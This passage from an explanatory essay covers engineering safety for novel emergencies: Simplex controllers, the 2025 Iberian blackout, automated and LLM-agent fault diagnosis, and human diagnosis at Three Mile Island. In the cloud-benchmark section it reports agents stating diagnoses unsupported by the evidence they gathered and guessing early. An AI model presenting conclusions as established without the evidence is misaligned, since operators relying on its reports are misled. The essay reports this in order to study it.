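The most general method backs up a complex controller with a simple one. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out this "Simplex" design around 2000. The complex controller, which might include machine learning, runs the machine. Engineers can verify the simple controller's behaviour mathematically. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the complex one did the worst thing it could before the next check. If it could not, the monitor switches to the simple one.

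Take a car approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second, with a simple controller that only brakes, at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the monitor checks every half-second and the complex controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the car could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s before the next check. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch while the gap is still at least 54.35 metres, rather than waiting until it is 40 metres.

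The calculation doesn't depend on why the complex controller went wrong, so it covers software faults that nobody has imagined. But it assumes the car can brake at a certain rate, and unforeseen conditions outside the controller can make that assumption false. On a wet road that allowed only 2.5 m/s², for example, the car would need 88.2 metres to stop from 21 m/s, and the proof would no longer apply.

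International guidance, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, already covers non-AI safety functions for equipment that an AI system controls. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) cite it in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They argue for leaving physical stabilisation fully automatic where people are too slow to act and keeping people responsible for high-consequence decisions, but they don't test this division.

Safe states also help with the false alarms that any sensitive monitor produces, provided that entering them disrupts little. The illustrative plant monitor described earlier raised about 53 false alarms a year. Nobody would mind if each one made a camera take an extra picture, but if each one shut the plant for a day, the plant would be idle for more than seven weeks a year, and its managers would probably soon raise the threshold or disconnect the monitor.

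### No safe state, or one that runs out

The only safe state for an airliner in cruise is steady flight. Automation that switches itself off when it cannot handle a situation does not put the aircraft in that state, because a person still has to fly it.

Other safe states last only for a limited time. Just after shutdown, a reactor's fuel still gives off roughly 6% of the heat it produces at full power. This falls to a little over 1% after an hour and about half a percent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to heat and boil away about 500 tonnes of cool water a day. The reactor stays safe only while somebody or something replaces that water or carries the heat away.

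At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the running reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck. Less than an hour later, the tsunami disabled most of the emergency power, leaving too little electricity to keep the reactors in a safe state. Unit 3 still had working batteries, and its operators kept the core cooled with steam-driven pumps for about a day and a half. When that cooling ended, they could not replace it in time, and the core melted.

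A third kind of failure is harder to see from inside any one plant, because each machine may protect itself successfully while their combined actions bring down the whole system.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. More than 50 million people were without electricity, some for up to 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, spent almost a year investigating the causes. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout caused by excessively high voltage. Grid defences mostly guard against a shortage of generation instead.

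The explanation depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment with electric or magnetic fields. It does no useful work, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a transmission line does both, producing reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbing it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power but still produces about the same amount, so the voltage rises.

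Wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that morning, much of it in the south-west. Only ten conventional power stations were providing the automatic voltage support the grid relied on. Few of them were in that region, and reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances. Spanish rules required most renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. The rules also let the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network run at up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, so there could be no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnected.

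#### What the operators did

At 12:03, power, voltage and frequency began to swing across Spain and Portugal about 0.63 times a second, and continued for five minutes. Investigators later traced these swings to the electronic controls of generating plant in southern Spain. At 12:19 a slower swing began, in which Iberian generators moved against those of eastern Europe for three minutes. Grid operators have to take such swings seriously because they can grow until lines disconnect.

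The Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. They reconnected lines in Spain that had been out of service, cut exports to France, and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. Because voltage dipped during the swings, the Spanish operators also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power and hold voltage down.

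These measures calmed the swings but also raised the voltage. Although the voltage was still within limits, the grid had lost much of what had been holding it down. With more lines in service and less power to export, each line carried less current and absorbed less reactive power, and some of the coils that could have compensated were now off.

In nuclear terms, the operators restored one function with measures that weakened another. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, reports more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period the operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors and reconnected five lines. Control rooms commonly have software that predicts the effects of such changes, but it tends to run every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch this quickly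 can make changes before it has assessed them. Nobody has published which tools the Spanish operators had or what those tools showed.

EPRI concludes from the repeated swings that the operators had treated the symptoms and not the cause. The repetition supports this less than it seems to, because the two episodes had different frequencies and the second was a well-known continental pattern. EPRI also suggests, more usefully, that hydroelectric plants might have damped the swings while also controlling voltage, though nobody has shown that the plants were suitable that day. Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and had an interest in how others judged the grid operator.

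#### The last 84 seconds

By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the 400-kV network was below 420 kV. The voltage then began to climb at many points. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and they absorbed less reactive power as a result, because their absorption was tied to their output. The other times and quantities below come from the ENTSO-E panel and from the account in Modern Power Systems.

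| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
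| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

High voltage can destroy a plant's equipment, so plants disconnect to protect themselves. But a plant that disconnects also stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for its neighbours. A grid can therefore collapse even when every plant follows its settings. Suppose, for illustration, that ten plants would disconnect after rises of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 kV, and that another plant disconnects. If each disconnection adds 0.5 kV, all ten stay connected. If each adds 1.5 kV, the first plant disconnects, which brings the total rise to 3 kV and disconnects two more. The rise then reaches 6 kV, which disconnects another three, and then 10.5 kV, which disconnects the remaining four.

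Many plants' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs, according to ENTSO-E, and some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay might have let a spike pass. The Granada transformer disconnected when the transmission side stood at 417.9 kV, below even the Portuguese limit, because its protection responded to the voltage on its lower, 220-kV side. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes passages explaining that the reason for many of the other disconnections is unknown because the owners said they had no fault recordings. It is therefore not possible to say how many plants needed protecting.

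The automatic defence plans then caused a related problem. They detected falling frequency and cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But customers' equipment absorbs reactive power too, so disconnecting it could only add to the overvoltage. The plans were designed for a different emergency, and Power Magazine reports that they worked exactly as designed.

People played almost no part in this. Nineteen seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the next large one, and the two countries began to fall out of step three seconds later. Counting from 12:32:00, when there was little sign of an emergency, the operators had 79 seconds. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at that point, and staff had no time to connect the rest, which had to be done by hand. According to pv magazine, they also had no live view of the gap between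 the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying.

The panel found no single cause and did not assign liability. Its simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more spinning machinery to steady the frequency would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised. It recommends automatic switching for shunt reactors, generators that respond to voltage, a 420-kV limit in Spain, checks on protection settings, and defence plans that account for fast changes in voltage. The Energy Policy Research Group (2026) at Cambridge reports that the Spanish operator has since begun authorising renewable plants to help control voltage.

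I think the strongest lesson comes from the half-hour before the Spanish grid collapsed, when people still had time to act. Automation can respond within seconds, but only if something is available for it to switch on. EPRI observes that running a grid with a larger margin gives operators time to work out what is abnormal. The 30-minute rule gives a nuclear crew that time, but the Spanish grid had no equivalent rule for voltage.

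### Questions to ask about a safe state

A designer who proposes a safe state should be able to answer these questions with numbers or test results.

- How long does it last, and what runs out first? "Indefinitely" is a good answer for a parked train and a suspicious one for anything with a battery or hot fuel.
- Can the machine get there with the fault still present? Try it with the main power off, one sensor wrong and the communications link down.
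- Does choosing it require a diagnosis? If the machine has to decide between stopping and pulling over, find out what happens when it misjudges the situation.
- What else does it push towards a limit? Check the effect on every safety function, including those that look healthy.
- What if every unit does it in the same minute? One generator disconnecting is routine, and so is one stopped car, but stalled robotaxis in San Francisco have blocked traffic. The answer usually needs a simulation of the whole system, using the settings that are actually installed.
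- Who bears the cost while the machine waits? A car that is safe for its passengers may be standing in front of an ambulance.
- Who can end it, and have they practised? Several regional attempts to restart the Spanish grid failed, and engineers had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones. The transmission system was not fully back until about four the next morning.

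## Diagnosing an unlisted fault by machine

Putting a system into a safe state gains time, but the fault still has to be diagnosed. Engineers have three main ways to automate the diagnosis, which differ most in the information each requires before the fault happens.

| Method | What it needs in advance | What it can offer for an unlisted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Matching symptoms to a list | Examples or descriptions of every fault | At best, the answer "not on the list" |
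| Reasoning from a model | How healthy parts behave and how they connect | The parts that could be responsible, but not how they broke |
| A language-model agent with tools | General knowledge from text, and access to the system's readings | A suggested cause in words, which may be wrong |

### Matching symptoms to a list

A classifier learns from examples to attach one of a fixed set of names to a pattern of readings. Suppose engineers train one on three pump faults: a leak, a blocked filter and a worn bearing. It scores how well the readings match each fault, then converts the scores into probabilities with the usual formula:

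probability of a fault = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the listed faults)

Suppose a program gives three listed faults scores of 2, 1 and 0, with a leak scoring highest, and converts the scores to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Then a valve sticks, which is not on the list and resembles none of the three faults, so the scores are −8, −9 and −10. The operator still sees "leak, 67%" because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores.

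More examples of the same three faults would not help, because the formula divides 100% of the probability among the listed faults. That leaves none for any other explanation, so the formula must mislabel any new fault.

The obvious remedy is to add an "unknown" class. The program can check the scores before converting them to probabilities and report "unknown" if the highest is too low. As with image classifiers, this fails when a new fault shares features with a listed one, and training on additional unusual examples helps mostly with faults that resemble those examples.

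Even an imperfect "unknown" class is more useful here than one might expect given how rare novel emergencies are, because a diagnostic program runs only after something has gone wrong. If 20 of 1,000 real faults are unlisted, and a classifier labels 5% of the listed faults and 80% of the unlisted ones "unknown", it uses that label for 49 listed faults and 16 unlisted ones. About one in four of the faults it labels "unknown" is therefore new, though the other four unlisted faults still get a wrong name. By comparison, only one alarm in 554 was real for the illustrative plant monitor described earlier.

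Labeling a fault "unknown" stops operators from opening the wrong procedure, but it doesn't distinguish a sticking valve from a cracked casing. To locate the fault, operators need a method that doesn't start from a list of faults.

### Reasoning from a model of the healthy system

In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, De Kleer and Williams (1987) described the General Diagnostic Engine, a program that needs only the structure of a device and the function of each part. Its standard example is a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2, M3) and two adders (A1, A2). The five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. M1 multiplies the first by the third, M2 the second by the fourth, and M3 the third by the fifth.

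| Part | What it does | Healthy result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3 × 2 | X = 6 |
| M2 | 2 × 3 | Y = 6 |
| M3 | 2 × 3 | Z = 6 |
| A1 | X + Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | Y + Z | G = 12 |

The two outputs, F and G, should both be 12. G is 12, but F is 10. Nobody has yet measured X, Y or Z, the values on three wires inside the circuit.

The program first looks for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be healthy given the readings. A conflict is minimal if removing any one part from the set would leave no contradiction.

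The first conflict follows from the wrong output. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 6 + 6 = 12. Since F is 10, at least one part in {M1, M2, A1} is faulty.

The second conflict uses the correct output, G. If M3 works, Z is 6. If A2 works as well, Y must also be 6, because Y + Z is 12, whether or not M2 works. If M1 and A1 also work, X is 6 and F should be 12. But F is 10, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} must also contain a faulty part.

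A diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. A1 and M1 are in both, so either could explain everything alone. If A1 and M1 are both working, M2 must be faulty, because it is the only other part in the first conflict. M2 alone can't explain the fault, since its error would also make G wrong, so A2 or M3 must be faulty as well. That gives four minimal diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | X | Y | Z | What must be happening |
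|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 | M1 multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 4 |
| {A2, M2} | 6 | 4 | 6 | M2 gives 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 | M2 is 2 too low and M3 is 2 too high, so G looks right |

The table also shows that X is the best value to measure next. Suppose each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. Counting only these four diagnoses, {A1} and {M1} each have a probability of 49.5%, and the two double faults have 0.5% each. X therefore has a 49.5% chance of being 4 and a 50.5% chance of being 6. Y and Z are both almost certain to be 6, so measuring either would probably reveal very little.

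The expected information from a measurement with two possible results, one of which has probability p, is

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This comes to 1.00 bit for X, 0.08 for Y and 0.05 for Z, so the technician should measure X. If X is 4, M1 is the suspect. If X is 6, the technician should measure Y next. A Y of 6 would point to A1, and a Y of 4 to M2 plus one other part, which measuring Z would identify.

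The program never needed a description of how a multiplier breaks. Its reasoning would be the same if M1 had a manufacturing flaw that nobody had seen before. The program also handles several simultaneous faults without a separate entry for each combination.

The method has practical limits. Five parts have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of healthy and faulty, but 100 parts have about 10³⁰, so programs usually search for the most probable diagnoses and may miss others. Sensors are also noisy, so someone has to decide how large a residual must be to count as a contradiction. A false contradiction can lead the program to diagnose a healthy part as faulty.

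### A fault between the parts

The same circuit can illustrate a more serious limit of the method. A digital circuit carries each number on several wires, one each for eights, fours, twos and ones. For X = 6, the fours and twos wires are on. For G = 12, the eights and fours wires are on, and the twos wire is off.

Suppose a speck of solder joins the twos wire of X to the twos wire of G, in a kind of circuit where two joined wires are both off if either would be off alone. X drops from 6 to 4. G stays at 12 because its twos wire was already off. F becomes 4 + 6 = 10. These are exactly the readings in the example, although all five parts are healthy.

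The technician measures X, finds 4 and replaces M1. The new M1 seems to have the same fault. The wiring diagram shows no connection between X and G, so the program did not include one among the possible faults. A model-based method doesn't need a list of faults, but it relies on a list of parts and connections, so it can go wrong when the fault creates a connection not on that list.

A second test could reveal the mistake. If the technician changes the fifth input from 3 to 4, G becomes 14, which has its twos wire on, and X returns to 6. In the model, nothing connects M1 to the fifth input, so changing that input should not make M1 work again. When a part seems to recover after an unrelated change, the model is probably missing a connection.

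A model of 100 wires would need 4,950 entries to cover every possible short circuit between two wires, though most pairs are too far apart to touch. In the 1980s Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed starting with the normal wiring and considering shorts between neighbouring wires only when simpler explanations fail. To do this, the program needs a second model that shows where the parts physically are.

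The DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics in 1989 shows why the location of parts matters. A functional diagram would show three independent hydraulic systems, but their pipes ran close together in the tail, and fragments of the burst tail engine cut through them. A program using that diagram could have reported three failures, but not their common cause. Such a program would have the same difficulty with AI2379, whose green, blue and yellow systems are also separate in a functional diagram.

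### Agents that choose their own measurements

Someone who knows about solder or engine fragments can suggest a connection that is missing from the diagram. A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, might be able to do the same. When used as an agent, it repeatedly chooses a diagnostic tool, reads the result, and decides whether to investigate further or give an answer.

Most of the published tests use cloud software, in which many small programs (services) call one another across a data centre. Researchers can easily introduce faults into these systems. The symptoms also spread, so the service that reports an error is often not the one at fault.

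Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, injected 57 types of fault into two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. For each of 754 cases, they stored what the diagnostic tools returned so every agent could investigate the same incident. Starting from a complaint such as a failed payment, each agent had up to 20 steps to name the faulty component and the type of fault.

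Eleven models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket system. GLM-5.1 scored highest on the shop, with 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on the ticket system, with 68%. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy ticket cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The hard cases were slowdowns in which every service could look healthy, and the best model on them solved 29%. Easy faults often left an explicit error message. An unlisted fault is less likely to produce a message that names it, so the hard cases are probably a better guide to novel emergencies.

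The researchers also listed the facts an investigator would need to establish in each case, allowing for different ways of establishing them. GPT-5 gave the right answer without gathering all the evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket cases. Since it was right in about 68% of cases on each system, more than two-fifths of its correct answers were not fully supported by the evidence it had gathered.

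A manual check of 100 such investigations carried out by three models found that in 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source. In another 22, it had guessed while other explanations were still possible. Only five had reached the answer by a sound route that the researchers had overlooked.

In one case, a service's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the program's code, but it never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause. This is like blaming M1 in the circuit example without measuring X. The agent also had a list of permitted answers that included "artificial delay". The list may well have helped, and the agent would not have one in a novel emergency.

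How engineers organise the investigation affects this more than it affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in a plain loop and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowing each up to 50 tool calls.

| System | Measure | Plain loop | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Correct diagnosis | 81% | 86% |
| Shop | Complete evidence | 68% | 83% |
| Tickets | Correct diagnosis | 55% | 67% |
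| Tickets | Complete evidence | 38% | 81% |

### How the investigations go wrong

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure in the same field. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses with six open models, using single faults from two cloud systems. Each model could offer three guesses. The best model had the right location and type of fault among its guesses in 36% of cases on the easier system and about 9% on the harder one. Random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%.

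GPT-5 then labelled the failures in 3,073 of the investigations. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 30. Four failures went most clearly with wrong answers:

- fixing on one explanation early and neglecting the alternatives
- repeating steps without making progress
- picking evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it

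Each failure was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in accuracy. This doesn't prove that the failures caused the wrong answers, because a difficult case could make a model both repeat itself and answer wrongly. The models were also small or old by late-2026 standards, so the list of failures will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

Accuracy often improved when the researchers withheld the records of calls between services, apparently because these records were long and noisy and drew attention away from other kinds of connection.

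Engineers often try to prevent such failures by prescribing the steps of an investigation. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 90 cases from eight public data sets. They compared five published agents with partly fixed procedures to three simple set-ups that let the model decide how to investigate. One of the three set-ups only gave the model a package of evidence and asked for an answer. The table shows how often the first answer named the right component. The language-model scores are averages over three mid-range models.

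| Approach | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Simple set-ups | 65–77% |
| Published agents with partly fixed procedures | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

The fixed procedures could skip the decisive evidence. One agent could only choose among built-in steps, so it never read the logs unless its selected procedure included that step. In one case, the logs showed that refused connections to a stock-keeping service had risen from 43 to 609, while successful stock look-ups had fallen from 3,205 to none. Given that evidence, a model named the right service in a single call.

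A procedure that fixes in advance what to read has much the same weakness as a fault list, because its designers had to guess which evidence would matter. Past cases can also mislead, because similar symptoms can have different causes and the agent can't know beforehand whether an old case is relevant. When Wang and colleagues gave three models the records of successful investigations with similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the shop but fell from 58% to 56% on the tickets.

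Bi and colleagues required only the location of the fault, not its type, so their scores are not comparable with those of the other cloud studies. They also left out cases with several faults and cases with no visible evidence of the fault, both of which are likely in a novel emergency.

Of these tests, the one closest to a physical machine used a simulated espresso maker. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) gave 12 models readings from eight sensors and asked them which of nine faults the machine had. The best model's first diagnosis was correct in 61.1% of runs. For the three open models, the figure was 13–15%, barely better than the 11% expected from random guessing.

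After a wrong guess, the agent could take an action, such as refilling the tank, and read one sensor again. The most efficient model needed 1.74 turns on average, whereas guessing at random and crossing off wrong answers would take five. Some open models needed more than five. Giving them a running list of what they had tried and what remained made them much more efficient.

McCabe and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be checked without access to a model's inner workings. They asked a model the opening question repeatedly and measured how much its answers varied. Models took 4.85 turns to find the fault when their answers varied a lot, about as many as guessing by elimination, and 2.46 turns when their answers mostly agreed. An operator could treat wide variation as a form of "unknown", but agreement doesn't rule out a mistake the model makes every time. The simulation also showed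 after every turn whether a guess was wrong, and operators of real machines don't get that feedback.

### New faults, or only new incidents

For novel emergencies, the most important question about these tests is whether any of the faults were new to the models. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to real conditions. It uses published incident reports from five cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub, removes sentences that gave away the answer, and asks models to explain the cause in their own words.

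| Test | Possible answers | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 57 listed types of fault | The incident, but not the type of fault |
| Riddell and colleagues | 5 or 15 categories of fault | The incident, but not the type of fault |
| Bi and colleagues | A list of the system's components | Perhaps the incident, though the data were public |
| McCabe and colleagues | Nine listed faults | The machine, which exists only in simulation |
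| Tran and colleagues | Free text | Uncertain, since the original reports were public |

None of these studies deliberately kept a type of fault out of the models' training data. Wang and colleagues took many of their faults from official documentation and developer forums, the kind of text companies use to train language models. When they tested the use of past cases, they also put examples of every cause in both the experience pool and the test. Removing the answer from a published incident report may not make the fault new to a model either, because the model may have learned from the original.

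The studies therefore measure how well agents find familiar faults in unfamiliar incidents. This is useful because some novel emergencies are new combinations of known faults. But two of the cloud studies used only single faults and a third excluded cases with more than one, so these three provide little evidence about combinations either.

### Letting a simulator check the remedy

An agent that can be wrong should not act directly on a plant, so *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) puts a simulator in between. After a separate system detects a fault, a planning agent proposes a route to a safer state, and another agent turns it into commands such as valve positions or temperature targets. The simulator runs the commands, and a checking program accepts them only if they stay within the plant's limits. If it rejects them, the agents get the reason and try again. If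 they find nothing acceptable in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

The team tested this on two simulated plants, a mixing unit and a chemical reactor, using the small models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. They report that the agents found valid recovery actions quickly enough for both processes.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of the check, one based on rules and the other on simulation. A rule-based check takes almost no time and catches commands to valves that don't exist or moves that the plant's control logic forbids, but it will accept a temperature target that the cooling system is too weak to reach. A simulation can catch that too, but it takes longer, so the agents get fewer attempts.

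Both checks depend on knowledge of the plant, and an unlisted fault may have made that knowledge wrong. Suppose deposits nobody knows about have halved a reactor's cooling. A plan could then pass in the simulator, which assumes clean pipes, and fail in the real reactor. This is the same problem as with the unseen short circuit, but it now affects the remedy as well as the diagnosis.

The tutorial recommends comparing the plant's behavior with the simulator's prediction while a slow remedy is under way. If the simulator predicted that the temperature would fall two degrees in five minutes and it has risen one degree instead, the operators should stop and doubt the model. The three-degree difference is also a new clue to the fault. This method works best when the first step of the remedy is small and reversible.

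*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule to electricity networks. The language model may plan and explain, but every number must come from a trusted calculation program and pass a check. The paper's agent repaired 17 of 39 cases in which a simulated grid had broken its operating limits, and cut total violations by 52.3%. Violations like these usually begin with the loss of a line or generator that engineers have already listed, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would handle unlisted faults.

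Speed also limits where such agents can help. Vyas and colleagues consider models on remote servers suitable for slow processes that allow tens of seconds per decision. A few such decisions would have used up the 79 seconds the Spanish grid operators had. The tutorial also advises against using language models when existing rules cover the problem or there are few possible faults.

### From data centres to physical emergencies

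Accuracy figures from cloud tests, which involve faults such as a failed web shop, should not be applied to physical emergencies in aircraft or reactors. In *Cloud-OpsBench* the incident stayed frozen while the agent investigated, and reading a log changed nothing, whereas a damaged plant keeps changing and may have no sensor where the investigator needs one. Software also produces written error messages, which suit a language model particularly well. A cracked pipe may produce only a falling pressure reading, and the sensor reporting it may be faulty.

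The ways the investigations fail are more likely to carry over. Symptoms spread from one part to another in a refinery as they do in a data centre, so an agent could wrongly blame the component reporting the error in either. It may even be more likely to stop at the first plausible explanation in a plant, where the next measurement could mean sending someone into a dangerous area.

Before anyone acts on an agent's diagnosis, the agent should also state what else must be true if the diagnosis is right, and which reading would show that it is wrong. For example, if an agent had diagnosed faulty pressure switches on AI2379, it should have predicted that the control surfaces still had hydraulic power, and their failure to respond would have counted against the diagnosis.

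## Diagnosing an unlisted fault by people

People can diagnose unlisted faults because they know things about pipes, wiring and engines that no one has put into a model. But they usually begin by comparing the situation with events they have encountered before, rather than by reasoning from that knowledge.

### Recognition and reasoning

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about their hardest decisions. Contrary to his expectation, they had made about four-fifths of the decisions he studied without comparing options. They recognised the type of fire, and so knew what to watch, what should happen next and which action usually worked. The commander then imagined carrying out that action in the building. He went ahead if the imagined result was acceptable, and otherwise adjusted the action or considered the next most typical one. Klein called this recognition-primed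 decision-making.

People often diagnose a fault by thinking of a cause that fits the symptoms, then checking it by imagining whether it would produce everything they can see. In a novel emergency this check matters more than the first idea, but a busy person can easily skip it.

One of Klein's cases shows that the check can be useful even when the first idea is wrong. A lieutenant took his crew into a house with what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, the living room was too hot for a fire that size, and the house was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. He knew kitchen fires well enough to notice that this one was abnormal, even though he had not diagnosed the cause.

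The slower route is Rasmussen's knowledge-based behaviour, in which people reason from how the system works. They can find new faults this way, but not if they misunderstand the system.

Recognition is most misleading when a new fault looks like a familiar one. In August 2001, the pilots of Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, saw that one wing held less fuel than the other. Fuel imbalances are routine, and the usual remedy is to open a valve so that the fuller side feeds both engines. But a fuel line at the right engine had broken, so opening the valve sent fuel from the fuller wing to the leak. The total was falling much faster than two engines could burn it, which an imbalance could not explain, but for a time the crew suspected a computer error. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided to a runway in the Azores with no loss of life.

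### Three Mile Island as a diagnosis

The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also applied a good rule to the wrong fault. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Heat could no longer leave the reactor circuit in the normal way, so the pressure in it rose. A relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that sets the circuit's pressure, and the reactor shut itself down. This took about ten seconds and went as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

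| What the operators could see | How they understood it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light went out | The valve had closed | The light showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped |
| The water level in the pressuriser rose | The circuit was getting too full | Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water up into the pressuriser |
| The pipe beyond the valve was hot | The valve had leaked slightly for weeks and had just been open | Steam was still flowing through it |
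| The tank that collects the valve's discharge overfilled and burst its safety disc | They did not connect this with an open valve | The discharge had never stopped |
| The main cooling pumps began to shake | The pumps might break, so they switched them off | The pumps were moving a mixture of water and steam |

The problem in the second row did the most damage. The pressuriser normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it, and the rest of the circuit is full, so the pressuriser's level is a good guide to the total amount of water. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. Instructors had also taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small disturbance can raise the pressure enough to damage the pipes.

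About two minutes after the start, emergency pumps began injecting water automatically. The operators saw the level climbing, and a few minutes into the accident they cut the injection back sharply. That would have been right if the circuit had been overfull. But when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, the level is no longer a guide to how much water the circuit holds. As the pressure falls, hot water boils in other parts of the circuit and the steam takes up room, so the level rises while the reactor is losing water.

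A high level with a low pressure should have looked odd, since an overfull circuit normally has high pressure. The operators also had more than 100 alarms, and after eight minutes they found a real fault that had nothing to do with the relief valve. Someone had left the valves closed on the backup water supply to the steam generators. Finding this fault gave the operators a reason to think they had explained the disturbance.

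At about 6:20 a.m. Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had recently arrived, suspected the relief valve because of the low pressure and the hot pipe. Accounts differ on who first suggested closing the backup valve in the same line, but Mehler usually gets the credit. An operator closed it and the pressure began to rise. The diagnosis was still incomplete, because nobody realised how much water had been lost. The operators did not restore strong injection for roughly another hour, and about half the core melted.

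The same fault had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators there also reduced the injection when they saw the level rise. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was unharmed. No clear warning about the incident reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

### Why people keep a wrong explanation

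Psychologists call this fixation, or cognitive lockup. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) class it as a failure to revise an assessment. This definition is useful because it doesn't count a wrong first idea as the failure, and a wrong first idea is almost unavoidable when the fault is new. Woods and colleagues also hold that the same factors produce expertise and error. The operators' rule about the pressuriser, for example, was expertise on every ordinary day.

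A wrong explanation can persist for several reasons. People use it to interpret each new reading, as the operators did when they attributed the hot pipe to an old leak. It also affects what they check, and few people check a valve they believe is closed. Meanwhile, their own actions change the readings, so some symptoms really do have harmless causes.

A newcomer sees all the readings together instead of one at a time, and he has not spent two hours explaining them away. He can also ask whether the valve is really closed without admitting a mistake. The crew can easily lose this advantage by telling him their theory when he arrives. It would be better to show him the instruments first and ask what he thinks.

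Woods and colleagues also warn that people who know how an accident ended judge the decisions in it more harshly. In the table above, the middle column looks foolish next to the last one, which contains information the operators did not have.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 about four minutes after the plane left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. Pieces of a turbine disc cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines in the left wing. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of messages, many with a checklist, and the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them.

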